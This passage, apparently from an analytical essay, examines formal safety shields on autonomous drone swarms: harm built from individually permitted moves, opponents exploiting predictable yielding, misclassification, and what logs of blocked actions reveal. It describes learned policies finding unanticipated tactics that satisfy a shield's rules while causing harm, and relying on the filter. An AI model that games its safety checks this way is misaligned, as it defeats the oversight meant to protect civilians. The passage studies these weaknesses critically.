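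A drone can kill civilians even when its classifier labels the target correctly. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), operators had directed the drone towards the station, and its software then appears to have picked out the target by visual recognition, probably propane tanks. If the investigators are right about the tanks, the classifier may have labelled them correctly. In that case, a rule that allowed strikes only on objects labelled as fuel tanks would have permitted this one, because it takes no account of people nearby.

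### Harm made of permitted actions

Most swarm tactics are sequences of individually harmless moves. In Li and colleagues' work, for example, the pursuers cornered a faster evader against the edge of the arena. Suppose a similar team, armed or not, chases a vehicle through a town with a shield that keeps every drone out of a hospital compound. The drones could close off the other streets and drive the vehicle into the compound without breaking any of the shield's rules, since no drone would enter the compound, come too close to another or release a weapon.

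Engineers could add a rule against this once they had thought of it, such as one forbidding the drones to take up positions that leave the vehicle no way out except through the compound. This rule is much harder to specify than □ ¬zone because it needs a map of the streets, a model of the vehicle and a definition of "way out". The shield would also have to evaluate it for the whole team, since no single drone closes all the exits.

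The military trials suggest that such rules usually come from people noticing a problem. The X-62A programme added its ban on breaking the aircraft after the simulations had run without it. The 500-foot norm for human pilots long predated the contest, but the simulator did not enforce it. In both cases experienced people could recognise the problem when they saw it, and there were few enough flights for them to watch. But a swarm trained on billions of simulated engagements can find tactics that nobody has seen.

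Supporters can fairly answer that a shield is meant to remove a known set of outcomes, not to judge tactics, and that the remaining risk needs testing, limits on where and when commanders use the weapon, and people who can stop it. The disagreement is then about how much the proof should count in a decision to field the swarm. A reviewer who hears that a swarm is "provably safe" should ask for the formulas and for the sensor or classifier that each term in them depends on.

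The two sides disagree partly because they use "bound" differently. The wrapper bounds the states the swarm can enter, while the critic wants a bound on consequences. The two meanings are closest for rules such as the limit of two releases, because the number of releases allowed is itself a rough measure of the possible harm.

### An opponent who learns how the drones yield

In a June 2026 letter about the directive, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. He was worried about diplomatic damage, such as the loss of bases or overflight rights. A shielded swarm gives an adversary the subtler option of exploiting the rules without changing them.

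A barrier filter makes a drone yield by a calculable amount to whatever the filter treats as an obstacle. Because this response is short and regular, it is easy for a certifier to check and also easy for an opponent to predict. An opponent who has watched enough encounters could learn roughly when the drones slow down and which way they turn, then delay the swarm or draw it off its route just by flying near it. The separation guarantee may hold throughout, and the shield's log would show full compliance while the mission failed.

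The drones could vary their responses by choosing at random among the actions the shield permits. This would not make them less safe under the shield's model, since every permitted action is safe under that model. But random choice helps least close to a limit, where it matters most. The shield may permit only one action there, as in the tailwind example, where the drone could only brake. An opponent who pushes the drones to that point can predict what they will do.

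Another response is to yield only to teammates and neutral aircraft. The shield's rule then depends on whether each object is classified as hostile, as well as on its relative position. If the classification is wrong, a drone may still give way to an enemy that looks neutral, or may stop giving way to an ambulance helicopter misclassified as hostile.

Keep-out zones have the same weakness. An opponent that works out where the drones will not go can shelter there. Commanders have to accept this for protected places such as hospitals, because a shield that opened the zone whenever an enemy entered would no longer protect the people inside.

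### What a log of blocked actions is worth

For a commander who cannot interpret the network, the number of blocked actions alone is a poor guide to what it has learned to do. A shield with a more cautious wind model blocks more actions by the same policy. Because of action aliasing, a policy trained with a filter and no penalty for blocked actions can look reckless in the log when it has only learned to rely on the filter.

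Few blocks are no more reassuring. Under a shield without a separation rule, the Heron agent's head-on passes would have triggered none.

Changes in the number of blocked actions are more useful than the number itself. If a swarm flies similar missions with the same shield and goes from 2 blocks per flight to 30, the cause could be the weather, a retrained network or an opponent putting pressure on the drones. Engineers can tell these causes apart if the log holds each drone's observations, the proposed action and the rule that blocked it. They can feed the recorded observations to the old network on the ground and compare its proposals with the new one's. If the old network proposes the same unsafe actions, the retraining was not the cause. If the policy has memory, this test needs the full history of observations, so the log has to cover whole flights.

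For the rule about civilians, the blocks say something quite specific. Each one records that the policy proposed a release on a person whom the classifier had marked as civilian. If the classifier misses a share m of civilians and the log holds B blocks, the expected number of releases on civilians that the shield let through is

B × m / (1 − m)

With m = 5 per cent, 95 blocks imply about 5 such releases and 19 blocks imply about one. The estimate assumes that every block concerned a real civilian, that the policy proposes a release once per person, and that it is as likely to do so for civilians the classifier misses as for those it catches. The true figure would be lower if some blocks were false alarms, and higher if the policy had drifted towards the classifier's blind spots, which would also reduce the number of blocks.
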